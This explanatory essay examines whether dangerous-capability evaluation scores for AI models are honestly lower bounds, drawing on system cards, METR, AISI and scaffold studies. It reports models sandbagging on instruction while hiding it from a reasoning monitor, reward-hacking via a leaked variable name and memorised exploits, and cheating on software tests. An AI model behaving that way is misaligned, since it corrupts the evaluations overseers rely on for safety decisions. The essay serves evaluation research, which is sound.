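# Can dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models honestly be called lower bounds?

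## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the lower-bound claim

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attack a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Leading AI companies run these tests on new models, usually before release, and outside organisations run others. Developers use the results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, or whether to release it.

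An evaluation produces a score, most often the share of tasks that the model solved. Developers and evaluators often call the score a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much and that better prompts, better tools or further training would bring out more. This is a factual claim that can be false, even though it sounds cautious. Cheating by the model, exposure to the answers during training, and careless grading that passes wrong work can all push the score above what the model can really do. The label is honest only if these errors do not outweigh the ones that push the score down.

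### From a task to a decision

In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a long safety report, alongside its flagship model. One of the tests in the report is small enough to follow from beginning to end. OpenAI built it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The questions cover tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the laboratory bench or from colleagues and rarely write down. OpenAI chose this subject because it suspects that hands-on skill is one of the main things a novice lacks. The questions are unpublished, so they should not have been in the model's training data.

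Astra answered 63.33% of them correctly, below the 80% that OpenAI uses for comparison, which is the score from taking the most common expert answer to each question. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and Astra refused many of these. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal or evasive answer as correct. By that measure, Astra scored 90.00%, well above 80%.

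On 60 questions, the scores of 63% and 90% correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. The difference is the 16 questions that Astra declined to answer fully. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the line, so it would have had to get 10 of those 16 right. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, drops refused questions from the count, as OpenAI explains in the same card. Applied to this test, that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The same answers thus support a score of 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on whether the evaluator counts refused questions as wrong, leaves them out or counts them as right.

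OpenAI ran three other tests of laboratory skill alongside this one.

| Test | Line for comparison | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The lines in the table are scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI calls them indicative thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has two such levels. A model is "High" in biology if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if, among other things,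 it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Staff compile the scores into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which also weighs other evidence. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. On raw scores, Astra would have exceeded it on only two. The tacit-knowledge test is the only one whose result depends on how refusals are handled.

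### Elicitation and the direction of errors

Refusals are one example of a wider problem, which is that weak elicitation makes a capable model look incapable. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing power that an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, so its framework calls for the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps.

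How far a score falls short depends on what it is meant to measure, and that has to include the setting, tools, budget and number of attempts. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it ten long hacking exercises. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The nine solved exercises are the relevant result for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but the average is the relevant one if the attacker has only one chance.

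Once the target quantity is fixed, a score can have two kinds of error. Random error comes from chance, such as which questions happened to be in the test and which line of reasoning the model happened to take. It scatters scores in both directions and shrinks as the test grows. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best refusal-adjusted score in that model family on the same 60 questions was 84.1%, slightly lower than the older GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI thought the difference could be noise, which is plausible. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of such a score is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 60), about 4.7 percentage points, so even the model's lead over the 80% line is smaller than one standard error.

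Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, so a longer test of the same design does not remove it. When it lowers the score, the usual cause is under-elicitation, which includes a model withholding effort. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and when OpenAI also instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases. The experiment gives an idea of how large such an error could be and how hard it could be to detect, but it does not suggest that Astra held back in the real capability tests.

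The Astra card also describes upward errors. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of a flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the given flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI thinks such contamination may have inflated the results. In another test, on protein binding, some interim versions of the model inferred that exactly one of five candidates was right from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true".

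Reporting the better of two noisy results raises scores on average, even without any misconduct by the model. In a test of protein function, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35; OpenAI reported the higher figure. The choice hardly matters here because both scores are far below the 0.60 threshold. The results also show that a step meant to strengthen elicitation, such as training a model not to refuse, does not always raise the score.

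Put together, the relation is simple:

score = target quantity + upward errors − downward errors + random error

The net systematic error is the upward errors minus the downward errors. Apart from chance, the score is a lower bound only if that difference is zero or negative. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, but it found 8 of those answers online and would have solved 5 more tasks with better tools. The target quantity is then 47%, so a developer who reports "at least 50%" is wrong, even though the elicitation was too weak.

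### The claim in OpenAI's documents

OpenAI wrote the claim into its policy in April 2025, with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Because techniques for getting more out of models keep improving, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may turn out to do in use or misuse outside the laboratory. OpenAI is warning that a test today cannot rule out what users will manage with future tools. The warning does not cover leaked answers or bad grading, though other parts of the same chapter leave room for them. OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms as well as few misses, and it lists the methodological robustness of the results among the things that may bear on a threshold decision.

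The first models that OpenAI launched under this version, o3 and o4-mini, stayed below High in all three areas the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. By the summer of 2026, the company's models had crossed thresholds in two of the three, and the lower-bound sentence had moved into the system cards. In a July card, OpenAI wrote that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". The September card for Astra repeats this almost word for word. Both cards give the same grounds, all of them reasons why a score might be too low: more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, novel interactions and different scaffolding could all bring out behaviour that the tests did not.

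The later wording is also broader. The framework's sentence is about a single round of elicitation, while the one in the cards covers "evaluations" in general and introduces the whole chapter on capabilities. In the Astra card it therefore applies to ExploitBench, whose result OpenAI suspects is too high. It also applies to the tacit-knowledge test, although a few paragraphs later OpenAI calls the refusal-adjusted scores on that test "a conservative upper bound on performance". Both labels can be correct, because 90% is the most Astra could have scored in that run had it refused nothing, and better elicitation might still have led to a higher score. But readers can only work this out if they know which error each label refers to, and "lower bound" has several possible meanings.

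Outside evaluators have been more explicit about errors that make capability estimates too high. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning. It reported the result as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor. According to OpenAI, the institute added that contamination may have inflated the estimate.

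OpenAI may soon change the policy text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework after Astra came near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Astra card appeared about two weeks later and still included the lower-bound sentence.

### Three views of what a score means

One argument for treating scores as lower bounds is that a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model rarely builds a working attack by luck, so one genuine success shows that it can do so, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough. The Astra tests offer some support. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but when OpenAI's own experts gave the model web access, up to 64 helper agents and many hours of running time, it broke into a widely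 used browser. The targets and set-ups differed, so the extra resources may not fully explain the different results, but anyone who had read the first result as an upper bound would have been badly misled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary sharply critical of the company, also accepts that evaluations give a lower bound, but objects that safety decisions need an upper one.

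The asymmetry between success and failure is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the success being genuine. It also supports a claim that a model can do a task better than it supports a percentage score. A single success shows that the model can do the task once, not that it can do it 60% of the time. On a test with four options per question, guessing alone earns 25% on average.

The contrary view is that test scores overstate what models do in practice, because someone has chosen the problem, supplied the materials and made sure that a solution exists. In OpenAI's browser experiment, for example, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, and the experts established only afterwards that the version under attack lacked some of the protections in the public release. When an answer from Astra earned full marks on a biosecurity task for the first time, SecureBio's reviewers still doubted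 its efficiency and reliability, OpenAI reports, and left open whether it would work in practice. Most of the evidence in biology consists of written questions and predictions from data, and OpenAI concedes that laboratory studies might yet overturn its High rating.

Contamination may well have raised Astra's original score on ExploitBench, but the ability behind it was real. When OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, Astra still did far better than its predecessor. And when the experts pointed Astra at the official release of the browser, it adapted its attack in another 12 hours.

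Both views treat a tendency as a rule. It is safer to treat a score as an estimate with errors in both directions, and to establish for each test which error is larger. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench cannot understate its success rate on that test, however poor the elicitation, so it is a lower bound on that rate only if nothing has inflated it. Astra may be capable of much more on harder targets, but this score is not evidence of that. The tacit-knowledge result is harder to judge. Refusals lowered the raw score of 63%, lucky guesses may have raised it, and the adjustment to 90% replaces the error from refusals with an assumption that tends to overestimate. We cannot infer from incomplete elicitation alone whether the remaining error makes the score too high or too low.

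## Stating exactly what is bounded

Readers can check a claim of "at least 60%" only if the evaluator says what the 60% refers to. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) treats a capability as a property of a model over a whole family of tasks, together with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average success rate or the lowest success rate on any task. A test contains only some of the tasks in the family. The same results support a different number if the family or the rule changes.

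The claim also has to identify the system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's name and version, any fine-tuning, the type of access, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), tools, and the budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A complete claim might be, "This version of the model, with a command line, no web access and two million tokens per attempt, exploits at least 40% of browser flaws of this type on its first attempt." A reader can work out which errors would make that false, but can't do so for "The model's cyber capability is at least 40%", which leaves out the tasks and conditions.

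### Five meanings of "lower bound"

Even when the target quantity is clear, "lower bound" can stand for five different claims, and each is true under different conditions.

| Meaning | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model has built a working attack at least once | At least one success is genuine |
| Statistical floor | In this set-up, the model succeeds at least 40% of the time | The successes are genuine, the tasks and attempts are a fair sample, and 40% is the lower confidence limit, not the score itself |
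| Elicitation floor | With better prompts, tools or training, the model would succeed at least 40% of the time | The statistical floor holds, and anyone with stronger elicitation can still fall back on the tested set-up |
| Off-scale result | The model's ability is beyond what the test can measure | The test is accurate up to the end of its scale, and the model is clearly past that point |
| Real-world floor | Attackers who use the model would succeed at least 40% of the time | A floor holds for the set-up that attackers would have, and their task is no harder than the test |

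A 95% lower confidence limit is calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, the limit would exceed the true rate only 5% of the time. It is always below the score unless the score is zero.

OpenAI's sentence about one-time elicitation is a claim about an elicitation floor. Someone deciding on safeguards cares more about a real-world floor. To infer a real-world floor from an elicitation floor, the evaluator needs evidence that the test is not easier than the real task, and better elicitation cannot provide that evidence.

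### The argument from a success

The existence claim has the strongest argument behind it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task, such as finding a type of security flaw, "conclusively establishes" that a model has the capability. A model that could not do the task under any conditions would never have succeeded. A failure proves much less because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal.

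Many researchers now take this asymmetry for granted. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "a commonplace of AI evaluation that tests bound capability from below only", and cites Barnett and Thiergart for it. Mahran's own proofs cover only whether a model can tell two inputs apart. This is necessary for a capability but not sufficient, so the proofs do not show that a test score is a lower bound on performance.

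The weak step in the argument is inferring "the model did the task" from "the grader recorded a success". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would produce a correct answer to any question, including working attack code, but hardly anyone would conclude that it can write attack code.

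Repeated success makes luck a less plausible explanation, but it doesn't make other explanations less plausible. Harding and Sharadin describe a man, Kevin, who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have seen these particular vases before, with their labels. Or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case he could get every vase right without being able to detect a forgery. In a real case, researchers testing GPT-4's causal reasoning found that it had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its high score on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

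Whether a success is genuine also depends on the target quantity. On ExploitBench, Astra attacked using a flaw it remembered. That is a false success if the target quantity is the ability to turn an unfamiliar patch into an attack, but a genuine one if it is the ability to break into that version of the software by any route. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction. A model that repeats memorised answers lacks the general ability, they say, but has a specific ability in a setting where it meets only questions it has memorised.

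If a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart would expect a similar result on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. They warn that real-world performance may be much higher. It may also be lower, and the argument from a success gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

### Once, on average or every time

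Even a genuine success is compatible with a very low success rate. Suppose a model succeeds once in *n* independent attempts. The 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is the value *p* at which the chance of at least one success would be 5%, so 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The limit is 5% for one success in a single attempt, about 0.5% for one in ten, and about 0.04% for one in 128.

Similarly, a model that fails every attempt may still have a success rate above zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes a model's reasoning, uses the rule that if a model fails all 128 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3%. So a model with no observed successes could be more reliable than a model with one. To exclude lucky guesses, the paper counts a task as feasible only if the success rate is above a set minimum.

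Repeated attempts can make a low rate look high. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of success in one attempt, from the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, which is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts has a 40% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in a hundred. Extra attempts help less if the model makes the same mistake every time. If an evaluator allows ten attempts per task and reports 40%, a reader who takes this as the single-attempt rate will overestimate that rate eightfold. The ten-attempt rate is still the relevant one for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but the single-attempt rate matters much more for a novice who follows a model's laboratory instructions and cannot tell which of several versions is correct.

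Two models can have the same average success rate but differ in how many tasks they solve at least once and how many they solve every time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical models that attempt ten tasks four times each. The first solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The second solves nine tasks at least once but no task on all four attempts. Both could have an average success rate of 60%. But the first solves 60% of tasks at least once and the same 60% every time, while the second solves 90% at least once and none every time.

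Real models show a mixture of these patterns. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, gives GPT-5 as an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore fair to say that GPT-5 solved at least a third of these tasks every time and about two thirds at least once.

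To turn an average into a statistical lower bound, the evaluator has to allow for chance. ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%, contains 41 flaws. If these are a random sample of similar flaws, 41 successes out of 41 give a 95% lower confidence limit of about 93%. If the task that Astra solved with a different flaw counts as a failure, the limit falls to about 89%. The evaluator has to look for such cases separately, because the calculation does not detect them.

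Wu and colleagues show that random sampling is enough to bound a model's average performance over a fixed pool of tasks, with no assumptions about how the model works. A bound from one environment does not carry over to another. Unless the environments overlap in some known way, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of environments. Claims that a model always follows a rule, such as "it can add any two numbers", are harder still to establish. The model may make all its errors on a few inputs that nobody has tried, and Wu and colleagues prove that testing it from the outside cannot, in general, rule this out. A finite test can therefore establish a floor on average performance, but usually not on worst-case performance.

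### From the tested set-up to stronger elicitation

An early test of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, shows why evaluators expect scores to rise. Barnett and Thiergart recount that the model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. The Naptime project then gave the model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The rise to 71% is clear evidence of under-elicitation, but the further rise to 100% came from allowing more attempts, which changes the target quantity.

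The best available set-up cannot be worse than the one the evaluator tested, because a user can always go back to the tested one. The tested score is therefore an elicitation floor for the best set-up, but not for every change intended as an improvement. For example, training Astra not to refuse did not raise its protein-function score.

The user also needs access to the tested set-up. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may be able to use models without safety training, or train a model specifically for a dangerous task, when attackers can do neither. A score from such a test can be a lower bound on what someone could do after stealing the model's weights (the numbers that define it), but not on what a customer could do using the public product.

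The reasoning starts from the true success rate in the tested set-up, so the possibility of improvement does not make an inflated reported score a lower bound.

### "At least 16 hours"

METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, shows how easy it is to confuse these meanings. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 16-hour figure is therefore not the lower confidence limit, which is 8.5 hours.

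The explanation lies in how METR calculates the figure. It has a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays human experts to find out how long the work takes. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

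P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how steeply the curve falls and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

To locate that point precisely, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Long tasks are still scarce, although METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. "At least 16 hours" means that the estimate has reached the end of the usable scale.

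This problem can appear even when a model fails some tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

An off-scale result can be a valid lower bound. If a kitchen scale is accurate up to 5 kilograms and a bag of flour pushes the needle to the end, the bag weighs at least 5 kilograms. METR's scale, by contrast, gradually becomes less precise as the tasks run out, and the interval for Mythos Preview extends well below 16 hours.

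Suppose a company's policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 10 hours. Someone who read "at least 16 hours" as a confidence limit would conclude that Mythos Preview had certainly crossed the threshold. But the lower confidence limit is only 8.5 hours, so the model's time horizon could be below 10 hours. The company might still be wise to apply the safeguards, since most of the interval is above 10 hours, but it would be acting on a best estimate rather than a proven minimum.

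Even the 8.5 hours is a lower bound only with respect to chance. Cheating can matter far more than chance. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR's human experts also see each task for the first time, so its hours are closer to what a new employee or a freelancer would need than to what someone who knows the project would need. If task length is instead measured by an experienced employee's time, the published horizon is probably too long.

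### What a score estimates

A success rate describes what happened in a test. To treat it as a measure of ability, an evaluator needs some account of how ability produces right and wrong answers. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) call such an account a theory of capability and argue that most AI evaluations rely on one without stating it.

The usual choice is classical test theory, which researchers developed for human exams. It treats the observed score as the true score plus a random error that averages zero. A score is then roughly as likely to be too high as too low, so there is no reason to call it a lower bound. An evaluator who calls it one is implicitly rejecting the theory and assuming that the errors tend to make scores too low.

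Jo and Wilson agree that the errors of AI models are often systematic. Models respond to small changes in wording, to settings such as temperature, and to whatever else is in the conversation. For each question *i*, Jo and Wilson write the observed result as

φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(xᵢ) + *r*(h) + *g*(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's true score on the question, the next three terms are shifts caused by the wording, the settings and the context, and εᵢ is random error. A typical benchmark has only one wording per question, so the shifts from wording may not cancel out. But they can be positive or negative. The equation gives a reason to doubt that a score is unbiased without giving a reason to think it is too low.

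Another theory in Jo and Wilson's paper, the cognitive diagnostic model, makes the direction easier to work out. It assumes that a person or model either has the skills for a question or does not. With the skills, it may still slip and answer wrongly. Without them, it may guess correctly or find a shortcut. If a model has mastered a share *m* of the questions, slips with probability *s* and guesses correctly with probability *g*, its expected score is

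*m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*g*

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test with four options per question and guesses at random on the questions it hasn't mastered, so that *g* is 25%. If the model never slips, it has mastered only 60% of the questions. If it slips 10% of the time, it has mastered 69%, and if it slips 20% of the time, it has mastered 82%. The score is a lower bound on mastery only if the slip rate is at least about 11%. The evaluator can't work out the slip rate from the score alone and has to estimate it separately, for example by asking the same questions again in different words.

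Item response theory, which Jo and Wilson also discuss, accounts for the difficulty of each question, so two models with the same percentage of correct answers can have different estimated abilities, depending on which questions they got right. METR's curve is similar, with human completion time as the measure of difficulty.

Harding and Sharadin begin from the ordinary meaning of "able". On their account, a model can do something if there are conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They do not assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add, for example, if its answer changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording changes. A model that prints 57 because the user told it to print 57 is not adding, even if the question was 23 + 34.

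Harding and Sharadin's procedure is to discard the outputs that do not come from trying and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. This removes refusals, which make scores too low, and memorised answers, which make them too high. But the remaining questions may not be typical. SecureBio also leaves out refusals, so its result has the same weakness. If Astra would have done worse on the tacit-knowledge questions it declined than on those it answered, its score of 86% is too high for the full test. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

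They also accept that the required reliability depends on the ability. For some harmful behaviours, a single situation in which the model produces them may be enough to cause concern. The existence claim therefore matters more for dangerous capabilities than for most commercial uses. A coding assistant that works once in a hundred attempts is of little use to a company, but a model that builds a working attack once in a hundred attempts may be dangerous if an attacker can easily keep trying. In that case the evaluator should report one genuine success in a hundred attempts, but not present it as a floor on how often the model succeeds.

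## Measuring the errors that make scores too low

Saying that a model could probably have done better does not tell the reader how much better. To find out, an evaluator can change one part of the set-up, such as the token budget or the tools, run the same tasks again and compare the scores. Apart from chance,

shortfall of the original score ≥ new score − original score

The shortfall is the number of points by which a score is too low. Comparing the score with one from a stronger set-up gives only a minimum for the shortfall, because another set-up might do even better. The comparison is also valid only if the stronger set-up is one the evaluation is meant to cover and the extra successes are genuine.

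### Token budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tested Astra's mathematics, has measured how much a small token budget lowers capability estimates. Its *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, includes results on capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. For the best models at the time, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

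A small token budget lowers results on the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. About 8% of the hacking tasks needed 10 million tokens or more. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

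A sweep like this can be calculated from runs with a high token cap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a technical paper from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five public benchmarks this way. They recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first submitted a correct answer, and used this to calculate the share of attempts that would have succeeded at any smaller budget. Software replaced old parts of the conversation with a summary so that long runs could continue, and a model could submit up to 999 answers per run.

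| Benchmark | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
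| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems per model.

AISI's web page gives a much larger gain, about 25%, for the two software benchmarks. The figures are compatible because the web page starts from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from the largest budgets that published evaluations typically use. The 0.3 points therefore don't show that the budget hardly mattered in an evaluation that stopped at 1 million tokens, and the 25% is no reason to think a score is far too low if the evaluator allowed 16 million.

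### Rising and flat curves

The useful part of a budget curve is its right-hand end. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep it is there by comparing the score *y* at the cap *C* with the score at half the cap:

slope = (*y*(*C*) − *y*(*C*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model solves 57% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million. The slope is 3 / log₁₀ 2, or about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as a plateau. By this measure, all ten models that AISI tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

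A rising curve shows that smaller budgets gave scores that were too low. It is also strong evidence that the score at the cap is too low, since it would be a coincidence if progress ended exactly there. How much higher the score would go with a larger budget has to be forecast. In earlier tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so one could estimate the missing points by extending that trend. But AISI also warned that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and it still lists how to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question.

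McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved once any submission is correct, so the curve can never fall, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. In one version of the experiment, the software also told the model whether each answer was right. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The larger gain is relevant only to users who can check answers themselves, as a hacker often can.

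A flat curve is much weaker evidence than a rising one. On HealthBench, extra tokens in a single run barely raised scores. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten runs and counted the best one, the share of answers above a set mark rose from 50% to 78%. Someone who could not recognise the best answer would get less than 78%, but nobody could have told from the flat curve that using the tokens differently could help.

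The test's stopping rule can also flatten a curve. A separate model ended any run in which it judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. When models received no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of the runs on four of the five benchmarks. The models had mostly run out of new answers rather than tokens, and a different scaffold might have led them to try something else. So a plateau shows that using more tokens in this way no longer helps, but the model may still be capable of higher scores.

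Some evaluators deliberately accept scores that are too low. To track progress over time, AISI uses a simple scaffold and caps its narrow hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap recent models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. This is sensible for comparing models, but a result from a higher token limit is a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

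### Tools, prompts and technical failures

An evaluator can measure the effect of a scaffold by changing the software around the model while keeping the model and the tasks the same. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* with five models on 139 general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and a third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

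Claude Opus 4.7's scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks but by only 3 on the easier ones, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the difference was about 6 points on the harder tasks. These results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

Other evaluators cannot add the 28 points to their scores as a standard correction. Each evaluator's shortfall is the difference between the score with the best scaffold and the score with the one they used, which is zero if they used the best. Taking the highest and lowest of three noisy scores also makes the gap look slightly larger than it is. And the ReAct scaffold had different web tools, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

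METR found no such gap when it compared its default scaffolds with the specialised coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). Neither tool appeared to give a longer time horizon, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. For these two models, the claim that METR's horizons are too short because its scaffolds are basic would need other evidence.

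Starace's study also includes a technical failure, meaning one unrelated to ability. A fault in the connection to the model provider cut many attempts short. On the harder tasks, Opus completed only 82% of attempts with one structured scaffold and 79% with the other. When Starace counted unfinished attempts as wrong, the gap between scaffolds for Opus fell from 28 points to 14, because the fault had mostly affected the two better scaffolds.

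The evaluator can measure this error by reporting the score with and without the crashed attempts. But leaving them out can introduce a new error. Long runs are more likely to exceed a model's memory limit, so the remaining attempts may be easier than average. Fixing the fault and repeating the crashed attempts is better. Starace's script did this and never repeated an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. Repeating those attempts would have given the model extra chances.

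Evaluators used to rely more on judgement to measure these errors. In 2024, METR published example guidelines that divided failures by how easily they could be fixed. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals, crashes and cut-off instructions, had easy fixes that would work on any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, had no such fix. METR also described "tradeoffs", in which a fix for one task might hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

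In its guidelines, METR told evaluators to correct every spurious failure, either by repairing it and running the task again or by counting the attempt as a success. Repairing and rerunning measures how much the failures had lowered the score. Counting the attempt as a success assumes the model would have solved the task, so it can make the score too high, as counting refusals as correct can. METR had not run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "informed and reasoned guesses only".

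METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists more recent work that directly measures how scaffolds affect time horizons, alongside research on how benchmark success translates to real-world impact. METR describes its expanded task suite as nearly saturated. A better scaffold therefore has little room to raise the score, and comparing scaffolds on this suite may miss a shortfall that would appear on harder tasks.

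### Refusals and missing training

Refusals can hide an ability completely. In August 2025, OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Safety tests of the released version would have missed what an attacker could do by retraining it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

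Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The researchers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests until the model refused almost none of these requests. They also checked that its score on a general science benchmark had not dropped, because damage from the training could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of ability.

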